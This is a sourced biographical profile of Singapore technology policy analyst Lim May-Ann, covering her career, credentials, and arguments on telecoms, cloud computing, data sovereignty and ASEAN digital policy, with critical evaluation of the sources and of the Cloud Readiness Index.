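# Lim May-Ann: career and work in technology policy, from telecoms and cloud to data and AI governance

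## Who is Lim May-Ann, and what posts has she held?

Lim May-Ann (林美安) is a technology policy analyst based in Singapore. Lim is the family name, though many conference organisers print it last. She has worked in public policy for about two decades, and since 2011 her jobs have placed her between technology companies, governments and regional bodies. Her subjects have changed with the industry's concerns, from phone and broadband markets to cloud computing (renting computing power, storage and software over the internet), and later to data protection, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Her career is of interest mainly because people in jobs like hers, though they rarely write laws, draft the reports, rankings and consultation responses that officials read while writing them.

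Lim has worked for three kinds of organization, often for two at once. Policy research firms study and report on laws and markets, usually for paying clients. Industry associations collect fees from companies in one line of business and represent them to governments. Policy consultancies advise clients on what governments are likely to do and how to deal with them. Much of Lim's work also concerns the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the intergovernmental body through which the region's states agree on common plans, including plans for telecoms and digital trade.

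Most public information about Lim's career comes from Lim herself. Her December 2025 CV lists her posts with months and years. There are also many speaker biographies, but event organisers normally get these from the speaker, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

### The posts in order

The dates here are those of the CV, except for the last row.

| Dates | Organisation | Post |
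|---|---|---|
| Aug 2006 – Jun 2007 | World Bank, Singapore | Research assistant |
| Sep 2007 – May 2008 | Singapore Internet Research Centre | Research assistant |
| May 2008 – Jun 2011 | Singapore Institute of International Affairs | Manager for policy research, media and public education |
| Nov 2011 – May 2021 | TRPC | Research director, then managing director |
| Aug 2013 – Dec 2020 | National University of Singapore | Adjunct lecturer |
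| Dec 2013 – present | Asia Cloud Computing Association | Executive director to Nov 2021, emeritus director since |
| Jun 2021 – present | Access Partnership | Director, with three successive portfolios |
| Dec 2024 – present | Coalition for Cybersecurity in Asia-Pacific | Executive director |
| 2026 | Access Partnership Institute | Director |

She began her career in development work at the World Bank. There she supported the launch of the *World Development Report 2007*, on young people, and helped deal with civil society groups and the press around the 2006 joint annual meetings of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund. She first worked on the internet at the Singapore Internet Research Centre, part of Nanyang Technological University, where she managed the 2007 round of the Singapore Internet Project, a long-running study of how people use the internet, including its interviews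 and statistical analysis. She then spent three years at the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, a think tank. She ran its research and public education on ASEAN integration, sustainable development, and the haze, which is smoke from land and forest fires that drifts across Southeast Asian borders.

The CV probably leaves out some early work. ITU's *Lim May-Ann*, a speaker biography that the United Nations telecoms agency used in December 2014, lists the aid charity World Vision among her past employers, but the CV does not. The biography also credits her with "over a decade" of policy experience, although the first job on the CV began only eight years earlier. She took her first degree in 2003, so she could have worked at World Vision in the three years before she joined the World Bank, though no source dates the job.

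In November 2011 Lim joined TRPC (Technology Research Project Corporate), a Singapore telecoms and IT policy research firm. By her own account, she and its chief executive expanded it from four analysts to sixteen over ten years. Two years after joining, she also became executive director of the Asia Cloud Computing Association (ACCA). John Andrews, who interviewed her in that role, described ACCA's mission as being the voice of the technology community and speeding up the adoption of cloud computing in Asia Pacific. Its members included Microsoft, Cisco, the storage company EMC and the Australian telecoms operator Telstra, and they met every quarter in a different city. A biography from this period that the ITU used describes her as "lobbying for the acceleration of ICT and cloud industries" in several markets. At ACCA she therefore argued for cloud computing on behalf of companies that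 sold cloud services and equipment.

In 2021 TRPC became part of Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy founded in London, and Lim moved with it. She directed the consultancy's new research arm, the Fair Tech Institute, until the end of 2023, then spent a year directing its work on data governance (the rules on who may collect, store, share and move data). Since December 2024 she has been Director of Multilateral Relations, Data Policy, and Partnerships. According to her CV, she also built and led a team of ten analysts in Singapore, Seoul, London and Washington.

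In December 2024 she also became executive director of the Coalition for Cybersecurity in Asia-Pacific (CCAPAC), an industry association whose members include Amazon's cloud arm AWS, Cisco, Qualcomm and the security training company KnowBe4. Her employer, the consultancy Access Partnership, identifies itself as the coalition's secretariat in *The Top Four Cybersecurity Fronts Shaping Asia Pacific in 2025*. The arrangement is disclosed, and she had previously worked at a firm, TRPC, while leading an association, ACCA. But it means that a statement by Lim can be a consultant's advice, an association's position or her own opinion, and the title printed under her name is often the only clue to which it is.

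Her newest post, which is missing from the CV, is director of the Access Partnership Institute, according to Access Partnership. The think tank's research areas for 2026 are AI, health and biotechnology, and space technology. A 2026 speaker biography, *May-Ann Lim*, from the mobile industry trade show MWC Shanghai gives her the same title and lists her consultancy post as concurrent. She probably became director after December 2025, since she would be unlikely to leave the post off her CV. Access Partnership describes the institute as editorially independent and its research as self-funded or openly grant-supported. It also invites enquiries about commissioned work, with Lim as the contact.

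### Two titles on which the sources disagree

Lim's CV lists her as TRPC's research director from 2011 to 2018 and managing director from 2018 to 2021, but documents from the time suggest she was promoted much earlier. Access Partnership's *Singapore in 2013*, an article looking back on that year's startups, quotes her as research director. She has the higher title by 23 April 2014, in Access Partnership's *Managing Director Lim May-Ann on Talking Point* (2014), a short notice of a television debate on phone and pay-TV fees. An editor could have changed that headline when Access Partnership took over TRPC's old posts. But the ITU's biography of December 2014 also lists her as managing director, and the ITU had no part in the takeover.

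The change very likely came around the start of 2014, because two documents written that year are better evidence of her title at the time than a CV she wrote eleven years later. The CV's date of 2018 may mark some formal step, such as a seat on the company's board, or it may be wrong.

The ACCA title is harder to settle because the sources conflict. According to the CV, she stopped being executive director in November 2021 and became emeritus director, a title that usually goes to someone who has stepped back. Access Partnership's *Lim May-Ann*, a staff profile from her employer, matches the CV, as does *May Ann Lim, CIPP/A* from IAPP, the professional body for privacy specialists. But International Institute of Communications' *Lim May-Ann* pairs "executive director" with the data governance post she took up in January 2024, and MWC Shanghai still used "executive director" in 2026. World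 Economic Forum's *May-Ann Lim* uses both titles, executive director in the heading and emeritus director in the text.

Lim's biographies are not always up to date. In 2021 Development Asia, an events site, still described her as lecturing at the National University of Singapore, months after she had left according to her CV. Outdated text would explain the World Economic Forum's heading. It explains the other two less well, because "emeritus" had already appeared in her biographies while she ran the Fair Tech Institute, and "executive" then came back. The CV may explain this. Lim writes there of monitoring policy and drafting consultation responses for ACCA "for 12 years", a total she reaches only by counting years after 2021. Emeritus director is therefore the better supported title, but she seems to have gone on doing at least part of the job.

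### Degrees and certificates

Her first two degrees are in communications: a Bachelor of Social Sciences with honours in information and communications management from the National University of Singapore (2003), and a Master of Mass Communication from Nanyang Technological University (2010), which she finished while working at the Singapore Institute of International Affairs. An executive MBA from the Quantic School of Business and Technology followed in 2023. None of these is a degree in law or computer science, and the shorter courses she took from 2017 onwards look like an effort to fill both gaps:

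- diplomas in legal studies (2017) and in business and law (2018), both from Kaplan, a private college in Singapore
- a certificate in auditing information systems (2020)
- a diploma in computer forensics, the recovery and examination of digital evidence, also from Kaplan (2021)
- Certified Information Privacy Professional for Asia, or CIPP/A (2021)
- Certified Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, or AIGP (2025)

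The IAPP, which awards the privacy credential, lists it after her name, which is good confirmation that she holds it. The CV is the only source for the AI governance certificate. Its absence from the IAPP's profile of her is not evidence against it, because the profile describes a job she left in 2023 and the certificate dates from 2025. Biographies for MWC Shanghai and other events call the forensics diploma a "graduate diploma", a term she does not use in the CV.

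Lim's December 2025 CV also lists a Doctor of Education degree at Edgewood University in the United States as "in progress", with completion expected in September 2026. There appears to be no public confirmation that she completed it. Two recent biographies, MWC Shanghai's and Eco-Business' *Lim May-Ann*, do not mention a doctorate, but both may have been written before September. The CV's "in progress" is not a reliable guide to what came later either. It used the same words for a diploma in environmental and corporate sustainability that Lim had expected to finish in May 2025, and both biographies now say she holds that diploma.

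### Teaching, public appointments and voluntary work

From August 2013 to December 2020, while working at TRPC, Lim taught part-time in the department of communications and new media at the National University of Singapore. She had studied at the university herself, according to DatacenterDynamics' *May-Ann Lim*. She designed and taught a senior class on infocomm policy ("infocomm" is Singaporean shorthand for information and communications technology).

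Her most official role is a seat on Singapore's Data Protection Appeal Panel. Organisations and individuals can appeal to the panel against decisions or directions of the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the country's privacy law. MDDI's *Personal Data Protection (Appeal) Regulations 2021* (2023), a page from the responsible ministry, sets a 28-day limit for appeals. The minister appoints the members and picks one as chair. The chair may nominate a committee of at least three members to hear an appeal, under the provision reproduced in LawPlayer's *Data Protection Appeal Panel and Data Protection Appeal Committees*. Members therefore help to judge disputes over the regulator's decisions rather than advise the regulator.

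Lim dates her three terms 2019 to 2021, 2022 to 2023, and 2024 to 2026. The ministry's page doesn't list members, so the evidence for the appointment is her CV and biographies, which are consistent with each other. DatacenterDynamics lists only the first term, and the International Institute of Communications lists two terms ending in 2023. In October 2025, Singapore Technology Week's *May-Ann Lim* described her as still serving, which fits a third term. Neither the CV nor any of the biographies names an appeal that she heard.

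She has sat on the national technical committee for cloud computing and data standards since 2021, though her CV is again the only source for this. Such committees draft and review the specifications that a country adopts. A buyer can then, for example, compare the security of two cloud providers against the same list of requirements.

Lim has also worked with international bodies. According to Access Partnership, she has served on a World Bank Group private-sector advisory committee on cloud and data infrastructure, a World Economic Forum taskforce on digital ASEAN, and a team at the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on conflicts between national laws online. Singapore Technology Week also lists the expert group behind the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index 2024, which compares countries' cybersecurity efforts, and cybercrime training for law enforcement officials from five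 African states. Membership of such groups shows that the organisers wanted her or her employer involved, but not how much she contributed.

The evidence is firmer for her two non-profit posts, because the organisations themselves name her. One is president of the Singapore chapter of the Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes an open and widely available internet. Lim's link with the society goes back to at least 2013, when it sent her as a young ambassador to the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on how to run the internet. She later served on the chapter's executive committee, according to RightsCon's *Lim May-Ann*, and became president in January 2025. In *Singapore Internet Society*, a notice to other chapters, Lim (2026) reported that the team had spent 2025 moving the chapter "out of rejuvenation and into active status again", and that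 the annual meeting of 30 January 2026 had appointed her president for the year. The society's head office also names her as chapter president in Internet Society's *ISOC.SG meets Chris Locke (EVP of ISOC / MD of ISOC Foundation)*, an account of a visit by one of its executives.

Lim's other post is chair of the board of Engineering Good, a Singapore charity that builds low-cost assistive devices for people with disabilities and gives refurbished laptops to low-income families. She has held the post since December 2022, and a copy of Engineering Good's *About* page lists her as chair. She served on the charity's committee before that. According to her World Economic Forum biography, she also runs its laptop repair workshops.

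## What did she argue at TRPC and the Asia Cloud Computing Association?

In her writing from her early years at TRPC and ACCA, Lim repeatedly complained that phones, networks and data cross borders easily, but each government sets its own standards and rules. She usually proposed harmonisation, which means aligning those standards or rules so that services work across borders. She proposed it for mobile phones in 2012 and for data in 2014.

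### TRPC and the newspaper commentaries

According to Access Partnership, TRPC grew out of the Telecommunications Research Project, which Peter Lovelock and John Ure set up at the University of Hong Kong in 1993, and Lovelock later opened TRPC offices in Beijing (1999) and Singapore (2006). Around the time Lim arrived, the firm was publishing short pieces on subjects including mobile payments, 3D printing and Myanmar's telecoms market. It also drafted documents for others, such as a 2014 response to the Singapore regulator's plans for mobile spectrum. Ure ran an industry association, the Asia Internet Coalition, while he was a director of TRPC, which set a precedent for Lim's later double role.

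Lim's commentaries appeared in TODAY, a Singapore newspaper. In *Too costly to miss out on fibre*, published on 6 July 2012, Lim (2012) asked why the country's new fibre network had only about 150,000 subscribers, a take-up rate of 12%. She put much of the blame on installation. Some customers waited three months, and OpenNet, the company building the network, offered visits during office hours, when nobody was home. People who missed the installation round for their area had to pay S$220 in a high-rise flat or S$450 in a house, and businesses paid more than S$513. She wanted weekend visits, a second round for people who had missed the first, simpler prices, and help from rival operators, which OpenNet had refused.

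The waiting times are decent evidence that supply was a problem, but her foreign figures suggest that demand was weak too. New Zealand's network had connected 50,000 households but had only 500 subscribers, which slow installation can't explain. She argued that a country should build fibre before most people want it, because it is a utility like water or electricity.

Later that month, Lim (2012) explained in *Align standards to get 4G up to speed* why an early 4G phone might not get 4G speeds abroad, a problem buyers could easily overlook. A phone gets a 4G signal only if its radio covers the local operator's frequency band, and countries had picked different bands. Singapore was auctioning 1800 MHz, 2.3 GHz and 2.5 GHz, while American operators used 700–800 MHz and 2100 MHz, so a phone bought in Singapore would miss 4G speeds in the United States. An American phone was not much better,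 because AT&T and Verizon used different bands (704–746 MHz and 746–787 MHz). Apple had already paid a US$2.2 million fine in Australia for advertising a "4G-enabled" iPad that worked on American bands but not on the 1800 MHz band of the local operator Telstra. Operators also used different transmission technologies. Most had settled on LTE, but early networks in South Korea and Malaysia used its rival, WiMax.

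She urged regulators and industry associations to harmonise faster, and asked operators not to penalise early buyers if the bands changed. Her opening example suggests another solution, because older phones had failed abroad until people could buy "tri-band" and "quad-band" models, which required no agreement between governments. Her other reason for harmonising, interference, is stronger. If neighbouring countries use the same channel for different services, such as radio and mobile calls, the signals will clash near the border whatever phone people carry.

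Lim (2013), in *"Epic Fail" for Network Resilience*, blamed the structure of Singapore's telecoms market for the disruption that followed a fire on 9 October that year. The fire, at a Bukit Panjang exchange owned by the former state operator SingTel, damaged fibre cables that several companies relied on. Lim described how cash machines stopped working, taxi drivers lost their information network, and a third of one health group's clinics could not open patient records stored in the cloud. SingTel owned most of the fixed-line network and leased lines to its competitors, so a fire in one SingTel building also cut off other companies' customers. She warned that Singapore might repeat the mistake in its new fibre network if SingTel and two other companies, OpenNet and CityNet, consolidated into a trust that SingTel owned.

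The telecoms regulator, IDA (2014), later put the number of affected subscribers at close to 270,000 and fined all three companies. It also found that SingTel had no specific contingency plan for an outage on that scale and took almost 121 hours to restore its fixed lines fully. These findings support her argument about resilience more than her argument about ownership, since rivals leasing lines from any single owner would have lost service too. The weakness persists. In March 2026, a mechanical fault at one Singtel facility caused an outage of about nine hours for some 600,000 customers, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Telco resilience regulations under review following Singtel outages in March*.

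### Making the case for cloud computing

Lim signed the 2013 commentary as both TRPC's research director and ACCA's chair of public policy and regulation. Her ITU biography calls her work for the association "lobbying", and Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, also described ACCA as a group that lobbies on regulation.

The Asia Cloud Computing Association (ACCA) was calling for harmonised rules before Lim led it. In a 2011 press release for its first index, it quoted its founder, Per Dahlberg, as saying that the region needed to "harmonize the policy and regulatory frameworks" for digital trade. It is therefore hard to separate Lim's own ideas from the position she inherited, although she favoured harmonisation in her 4G commentary, before she ran the association.

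Lim was running both ACCA and TRPC when ACCA commissioned TRPC to research and write *The Asia Pacific SME Cloud Computing Attractiveness Index 2015* (2015), a report on cloud computing for small and medium-sized companies. The report's opening pages name both organisations, so readers could at least see the connection.

She acknowledged that cloud computing had problems. In a 2014 Insights magazine article on IBM, *As the world embraces cloud, will IBM's new cloud strategy survive*, she pointed out that a company renting its computing no longer owns it as an asset, which had caused trouble for companies preparing to sell shares. She also told the magazine that foreign firms in Asia had to deal with many languages, a shortage of local talent and "a lot of historical protectionism".

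Lim wrote two articles on cloud policy for the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region. *How Policy Makers Can Help Startups Leverage Cloud Computing*, listed on the bank's profile of her, argues that governments should help start-ups grow and treat cloud computing as one of the foundations. A caption in the article recommends introducing cloud technology early in education, because many people don't know what the services offer. The summary of her other article, published on Development Asia, says that "moving systems into a cloud environment future-proofs public services." Her account of the Bukit Panjang fire shows a limit to that claim. The clinics lost access to their patient records because the records were in the cloud and the network was down.

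### How the Cloud Readiness Index works

ACCA's best-known product, the Cloud Readiness Index, ranks Asia-Pacific economies by how prepared they are to adopt cloud computing. ACCA launched it in June 2011, according to Daily FT's *Asia's cloud readiness measured* (2011), five months before Lim joined TRPC. Galexia (2012), a consultancy whose research went into the second edition, announced that edition in November 2012.

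The third edition, the Asia Cloud Computing Association's *Cloud Readiness Index 2014* (2014), was the first after she became executive director. She appears in its acknowledgements as one of six members of a working group, alongside Lovelock and people from Cisco, Microsoft, the hosting company CenturyLink and a Malaysian cloud information centre. The index gave each of 14 economies a score out of ten on ten parameters and added them up. The highest and lowest ranked ASEAN countries show how this worked:

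| Parameter | Main input | Singapore | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | Surveys of privacy laws | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| International connectivity | Undersea cable capacity per person | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Data sovereignty | ACCA's own study of national rules | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Broadband quality | Measured connection speeds | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Government regulation and usage | World Economic Forum technology scores | 6.1 | 3.8 |
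| Power grid and green policy | World Economic Forum energy scores | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Intellectual property protection | World Economic Forum competitiveness scores | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Business sophistication | World Economic Forum competitiveness scores | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Data centre risk (higher is safer) | Consultants' risk index | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Freedom of information | Press and internet freedom ratings, access to digital content | 8.6 | 7.0 |
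| Total | | 74.8 | 47.8 |

(The Vietnam column adds up to 47.9, presumably because of rounding.)

Most of the work lay in converting unlike figures to the same ten-point scale, and the choice of conversion matters. ACCA calculated the broadband score like this:

score = 2.5 × log₁₀(average peak speed × percentage of connections above 4 Mbps)

The logarithm shrinks large gaps. Singapore's 8.8 is less than three times Indonesia's 3.1, but the product inside the brackets, calculated backwards from those figures, was about 190 times larger for Singapore.

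The index's parameters also changed between editions. The first index, as listed in Computerwoche's *Asia group launches cloud index, cloud map*, included internet filtering, global risk and general ICT development. By 2014 ACCA had parameters for freedom of information, data centre risk, intellectual property and data sovereignty. That year it also added two measures to the privacy score: whether companies must register locally as handlers of personal data, and whether a country's privacy law applies beyond its borders. Some of the movement in the rankings may therefore come from changes in what the index measured. ACCA's *Cloud Readiness Index 2018* (2018) grouped the parameters into segments, and its *Cloud Readiness Index 2020* (2020) compared ranks and average segment scores with those of 2018.

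In 2014 Japan came first. Among the ASEAN countries, Singapore was 4th, Malaysia 8th, Thailand 9th, the Philippines 10th, Indonesia 12th and Vietnam 14th. The order near the top deserves very little weight, because Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong, in third to fifth place, were within 0.4 points of each other out of 100. It also depends on privacy and sovereignty, the two parameters closest to ACCA's lobbying. The sovereignty score partly reflects how freely data may leave a country, so a government that restricts transfers can lose marks even if it has good reasons. Without those two parameters, Singapore would move from fourth to first and Japan from first to fourth.

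The rankings in the lower half change much less. With the same two parameters removed, Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia keep their ranks, and Vietnam rises one place. It is fair to conclude that most of ASEAN had weaker networks and institutions than Japan or Australia. But none of the ten parameters measures how many people or companies used cloud services, so the index can't show that a higher score leads to more adoption. A rise in rank didn't always mean good prospects either. Thailand climbed four places, but ACCA wrote in the same report that the country's cloud development "does not look promising" because of political deadlock.

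Officials paid attention to the ranking, and the 2014 report includes approving quotes from the head of Singapore's national cloud computing office and the top civil servant in Thailand's technology ministry. A ranking lets a government easily compare itself with its neighbours, so it is an effective lobbying tool even when the differences are tiny.

### From a ranking to a regional data plan

Lim (2014) used the results in *Cloud computing and connectivity in ASEAN*, published in TODAY on 11 June 2014. ASEAN had set a 2015 deadline for creating a single market, and she took its members' low rankings as a sign that the region was not ready to compete. She proposed that ASEAN merge its overlapping connectivity plans into one blueprint when it wrote its next ICT masterplan. She also wanted it to harmonise its rules on exchanging data, so that the ASEAN Single Window, a system for clearing cargo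 through customs, could also let companies verify and share data. Finally, she suggested that it start discussing common data sharing policies for particular sectors, such as healthcare, finance and banking, as a step towards a "regional digital free-trade zone".

The case for a single blueprint is the weakest. Lim argued that leading countries have national technology plans, and gave Singapore and Malaysia as examples. But Malaysia ranked eighth of 14, and countries below it had plans too. Thailand was drafting its third five-year ICT masterplan, and China, in 11th place, was piloting cloud centres under a five-year plan. National plans therefore don't explain which countries ranked highest, and the index did not assess regional plans.

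A sector-by-sector approach was more practical because banks and hospitals already answer to their own regulators. ACCA later applied this approach to finance in a report comparing the rules for banks and other financial companies in 14 markets, including rules on where data may be stored. The Philippine law firm SyCipLaw, which contributed to the work, describes the report in its notice *Asia Financial Services Ready for the Cloud*.

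### Who controls data that has left the country?

The main objection to Lim's proposals is about sovereignty. When a hospital's records move to a data centre abroad, the authorities there may be able to demand them, and the patients' own government may be unable to protect them. Lim did not address this in her June commentary, but ACCA had studied the subject in *The Impact of Data Sovereignty on Cloud Computing in Asia* (2013) and acknowledged in the 2014 index that customers were asking whose laws apply to data hosted offshore.

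Its fullest reply was the Asia Pacific Carriers' Coalition and Asia Cloud Computing Association's *Report on Cloud Data Regulations* (2014), which came out the same month as her commentary. The carriers' coalition, which represents telecoms operators, commissioned the study. It had also opposed the SingTel consolidation that Lim criticised in 2013. TRPC probably wrote the report, since Access Partnership lists it among the firm's 2014 output as a joint report "for" the two associations. Lim led one of the associations, but this doesn't establish that she wrote the report.

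The study is mostly about the cost of complying with many different laws. Malaysia, for instance, required companies handling personal data to register and list every country to which they might send it, directly or indirectly. The associations argued that such complexity favours large multinationals, which can afford the lawyers, over local carriers. They were also sceptical of localisation rules, which make companies keep data or build data centres inside the country. Even a fairly small data centre could cost more than US$50 million, and they doubted that keeping data in the country would make it safer from hackers. They cited a think tank's estimate that requiring every sector to keep its data local would take 0.7% off projected growth in Indonesia and 1.8% in Vietnam. Because it covers every sector, the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a rule covering only health or bank records.

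On sovereignty itself, the associations offered a compromise. Governments would sort data into categories, with the strictest controls on national security material and self-regulation for a company's own business data. Sensitive personal data could stay in the country or leave only under special conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. The study also recommended that:

- every economy join the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification scheme run by the regional forum APEC
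- regulators approve a data transfer contract automatically if it resembles one they have already approved
- countries use the same legal terms and standard contracts
- companies protect transfers with common encryption standards.

This is more moderate than one might expect from two industry groups. They explicitly rejected the US Chamber of Commerce's advice to press for outright repeal of localisation laws, and accepted that developing countries have good reasons to protect citizens' data and build up local providers. They still wanted governments to reconsider limits on foreign ownership of data centres, and loosening those limits would have suited foreign investors.

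The compromise only partly meets the objection. Sorting data helps with the most sensitive records, but everything else would still move to places where another government's courts have power. One of the study's examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. SWIFT faced a complaint that it had improperly given the US Treasury personal information from Canadian banks, and Canada's privacy commissioner decided that Canadian law applied to the company. The associations used the case to show how uncertain the law is for companies, but a Canadian bank customer might see it as a reason to keep data in Canada. Encryption is a better answer if the keys stay in the home country, but a cloud company usually has to decrypt data to process it, though not to store it.

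### The ASEAN ICT masterplans

TRPC was already advising the bloc when Lim wrote about ASEAN's next masterplan. In 2013 the firm carried out the mid-term review of the plan for 2011 to 2015. According to IMDA's *Mid-Term Review of the ASEAN ICT Masterplan 2015 (AIM2015)* (2013), a fact sheet from Singapore's regulator, TRPC found about two-thirds of the plan complete and the rest on track. Lovelock, in *ASEAN ICT Masterplan (AIM 2015) Review*, was slightly less positive, reporting that 86% of the plan's 29 action points were complete or on course, which leaves four that were neither.

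TRPC then wrote the next plan, the ASEAN ICT Masterplan 2020, for Viet Nam's Ministry of Information and Communications. ASEAN credits the firm on the last page and names no individual authors. MWC Shanghai's biography of Lim says she was actively involved in drafting it. This is plausible because she was TRPC's managing director at the time, but there is no independent account of which parts she worked on.

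Within about 18 months, Lim, as head of a cloud industry association, had publicly called for certain measures in the next masterplan, and the research firm she managed had written that plan for governments. Some of its contents match her earlier arguments. Under the plan, ASEAN was to promote cloud computing in the public and private sectors, explore a model "Trusted Cloud Platform", coordinate radio spectrum across borders and develop regional guidelines on personal data protection.

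The overlap is weaker evidence of her influence than it looks. ASEAN's previous plan, launched in January 2011 before she joined TRPC, already included harmonising ICT rules and studying cheaper roaming. Her more distinctive proposal from June 2014, data sharing agreements for health and finance, is not among the new plan's action points on cloud computing or data protection.

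## What has she done at Access Partnership and its Fair Tech Institute?

Lim joined the consultancy Access Partnership in June 2021, when it took over the firm she managed. She has since written for a United Nations commission, taken charge of a cybersecurity industry association and directed two research institutes that belong to the consultancy. Much of this work was for public bodies, but Access Partnership earns money by helping technology companies enter markets, which raises the question of how independent its research can be.

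### The merger of June 2021

Access Partnership (2021) announced on 1 June that it had "integrated" TRPC. The firms combined their Singapore operations under Access Partnership's name and planned a new office in Sydney. Faegre Drinker (2021), a law firm that worked on the deal, also called it an integration, but the International Institute of Communications' profile of TRPC's co-founder, *Peter Lovelock (Dr)*, calls it an acquisition. "Acquisition" is probably the plainer word, since only Access Partnership's name survived. Neither the announcement nor the law firm's notice gives a price.

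TRPC brought contacts across Asia and clients including development funds, telecoms companies and the financial industry, whereas Access Partnership worked mainly with technology companies. In its podcast description, Access Partnership says it has helped them "expand their products and services to new markets since 1999", while also advising governments. It sells help with every stage of regulation, from predicting new rules and proposing policies to complying with them.

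The Fair Tech Institute was the part of the merged firm meant to work with governments. Access Partnership asked it to advise them and to develop good practice on subjects such as cybersecurity, data governance, online content and sustainability. The name was provisional in the announcement, but the institute kept it. *Fair Tech Institute* (2025), a directory entry by the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation that works on data governance, describes the institute as a think tank in Singapore with its own database of policy issues.

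### Two leaders, then two institutes

The announcement named Lovelock as the institute's leader, but Lim's CV lists her as its director from the month of the merger until December 2023. Both can be right, since the two held different titles. The International Institute of Communications lists Lovelock as "Principal, Fair Tech Institute". In September 2023, the Broadband Commission's *The State of Broadband 2023* credited Lim as the institute's director and Lovelock as Access Partnership's "Head of Fair Tech Policy". Most likely, Lovelock was the senior figure, in charge of the wider policy work, and Lim ran the institute. Her start date is less certain, because it rests on her CV and the announcement mentions only Lovelock.

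There is less public information about her next two posts. In 2024 she headed the data governance practice at Access Partnership, and her profile then listed an unusually wide range of subjects, from blockchain and the metaverse to access to finance. Since December 2024 her title has included "multilateral relations", which normally means dealing with bodies that many governments belong to. Her Access Partnership staff page lists several that she has worked with, including APEC, INTERPOL, the Council of Europe and the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

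The Access Partnership Institute, which Lim also directs, appears to have taken over the function of the Fair Tech Institute, but there is no public statement that it is a replacement. Both present themselves as think tanks within the same consultancy, but they cover different subjects. The Fair Tech Institute worked on the rules for data, online content and networks, while the new institute's subjects for 2026 are AI, health and space. Access Partnership promises reports, "policy blueprints" and "impact sprints" from the new institute, and does not mention the Fair Tech Institute on its page.

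### A guidebook for police forces

INTERPOL published its *National Cybercrime Strategy Guidebook* in April 2021, two months before the merger. Lim lists it in her CV under her Access Partnership job, but INTERPOL names her as one of three authors and gives her affiliation as TRPC. The other two, Shane Cross and Simon Hirrle, worked for INTERPOL.

The book grew out of a project, paid for by a Japanese-ASEAN fund, to improve ASEAN countries' ability to fight cybercrime. In the first phase, INTERPOL assessed individual countries and found that many lacked an adequate cybercrime strategy. The second phase began with a week-long workshop for police, national cyber agencies and outside advisers. More experts then commented on the book's text.

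The authors begin with the awkward fact that there is no universally accepted definition of cybercrime. They separate cyber-dependent crime, such as hacking, which needs a computer, from cyber-enabled crime, such as fraud, which a computer only makes easier. They then list six conditions that help criminals:

- more people online who know little about security
- staff working remotely on weaker networks
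- connected homes and cities
- increasingly skilled attackers
- victims who don't report crimes
- gaps and conflicts between national laws

Most of the rest describes how a government can prepare, draft, adopt and carry out a strategy, then measure the results and revise it. A template at the end has spaces for the country's current situation, its vision, its objectives and the actions that would meet them. INTERPOL presents these as options for governments to consider, and explicitly declines to endorse the template as an effective strategy.

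Her biographies vary in how accurately they credit her for the guidebook. Her CV accurately calls her "one of the named primary authors". MWC Shanghai says in one place that she "authored" the guidebook for emerging markets with INTERPOL and the Council of Europe, but INTERPOL lists no Council of Europe author and wrote the book for any country.

### Broadband and cybersecurity for the United Nations

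Lim had a larger role in *The State of Broadband 2023*. The Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO run, says she wrote it with inputs from Lovelock and that three ITU officials gave direction and guidance. But the Commission describes the report as collaborative and does not attribute its views to any single person or organisation. The contributors and reviewers included the commissioners from Ericsson, Nokia, Verizon and Meta, as well as UN agencies and governments.

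The report tracks seven targets: universal broadband policies, affordable service, getting everyone online, digital skills, digital finance, small businesses online, and equal access for women. It reports that 2.6 billion people are offline, down from 2.7 billion a year earlier, and warns that market trends may be too weak to connect everyone by 2030. Its case studies include Brazil's instant payment system Pix and a project that had mapped a million schools in order to connect them.

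In 2012, Lim urged Singapore to build fibre before most people wanted it. One passage in the 2023 report departs from that position, treating "build it first, and the demand will come" as an argument from the past because demand is now "substantial and sustained", especially in poorer countries. The remaining problem is partly a "usage gap", meaning that some people live within reach of a network but don't use it. This is close to the weak take-up she described in 2012.

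The five closing recommendations are mostly about money. They include finding more contributors to pay for networks and reforming universal service funds, which many countries use to subsidise connections that companies would not build on their own. The participating companies had a direct interest in who pays, since telecoms operators have long wanted internet platforms to share the cost of networks and platforms have resisted. The phrase "Broaden contributor base" may have been included because it is vague enough for both to accept.

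Lim's part in the ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) was much smaller. The index scores 194 countries on their laws, technical capabilities, national organisation, training and cooperation. The ITU lists Lim among the experts it thanks for improving the questionnaire, recommending weights and developing a system of tiers, a group it says had 140 members. Her CV's description of her as a "named contributor" is fair.

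The tiers avoid one weakness of the Cloud Readiness Index, which ranked countries on tiny differences in score. The ITU put 46 countries in the top tier and 14 in the bottom one. It credits another expert, Winston Oyadomari, with leading the discussion of the tiers. The ITU's index still has the other weakness, because it measures what governments have committed to. The ITU concedes in the foreword that the next step is making sure those efforts work.

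### The cybersecurity coalition and the Hanoi convention

CCAPAC existed years before Lim ran it. A brochure from CCAPAC (2020) lists Amazon's cloud arm, Cisco, Intel and a medical technology company as members, with Access Partnership already the secretariat. The coalition's 2023 report on supply chains for critical computer systems called for cooperation between companies and governments, experimentation, stronger infrastructure and joint training. Access Partnership's announcement of the report, *CCAPAC Annual Report* (2023), uses the phrase "Access Partnership's Coalition", which suggests that the two are closely tied.

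According to her CV, Lim ensured that CCAPAC contributed to Singapore's 2024 masterplan for operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as power stations). She became executive director only in December of that year, so if the claim is right, she must have done most of the work earlier, presumably from the secretariat.

The clearest statement of the coalition's position under her leadership is an unsigned May 2025 article, which Access Partnership republished. It warns of ransomware, state-backed spying, geopolitical conflict and weak links in supply chains. Its first recommendation is to harmonise cybersecurity rules across ASEAN, a long-standing theme of Lim's, though nothing identifies her as the writer. The article also blames Vietnam's data localisation and Indonesia's limits on data transfers for slowing a common regional response, but does not explain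 how keeping data within a country weakens its defences.

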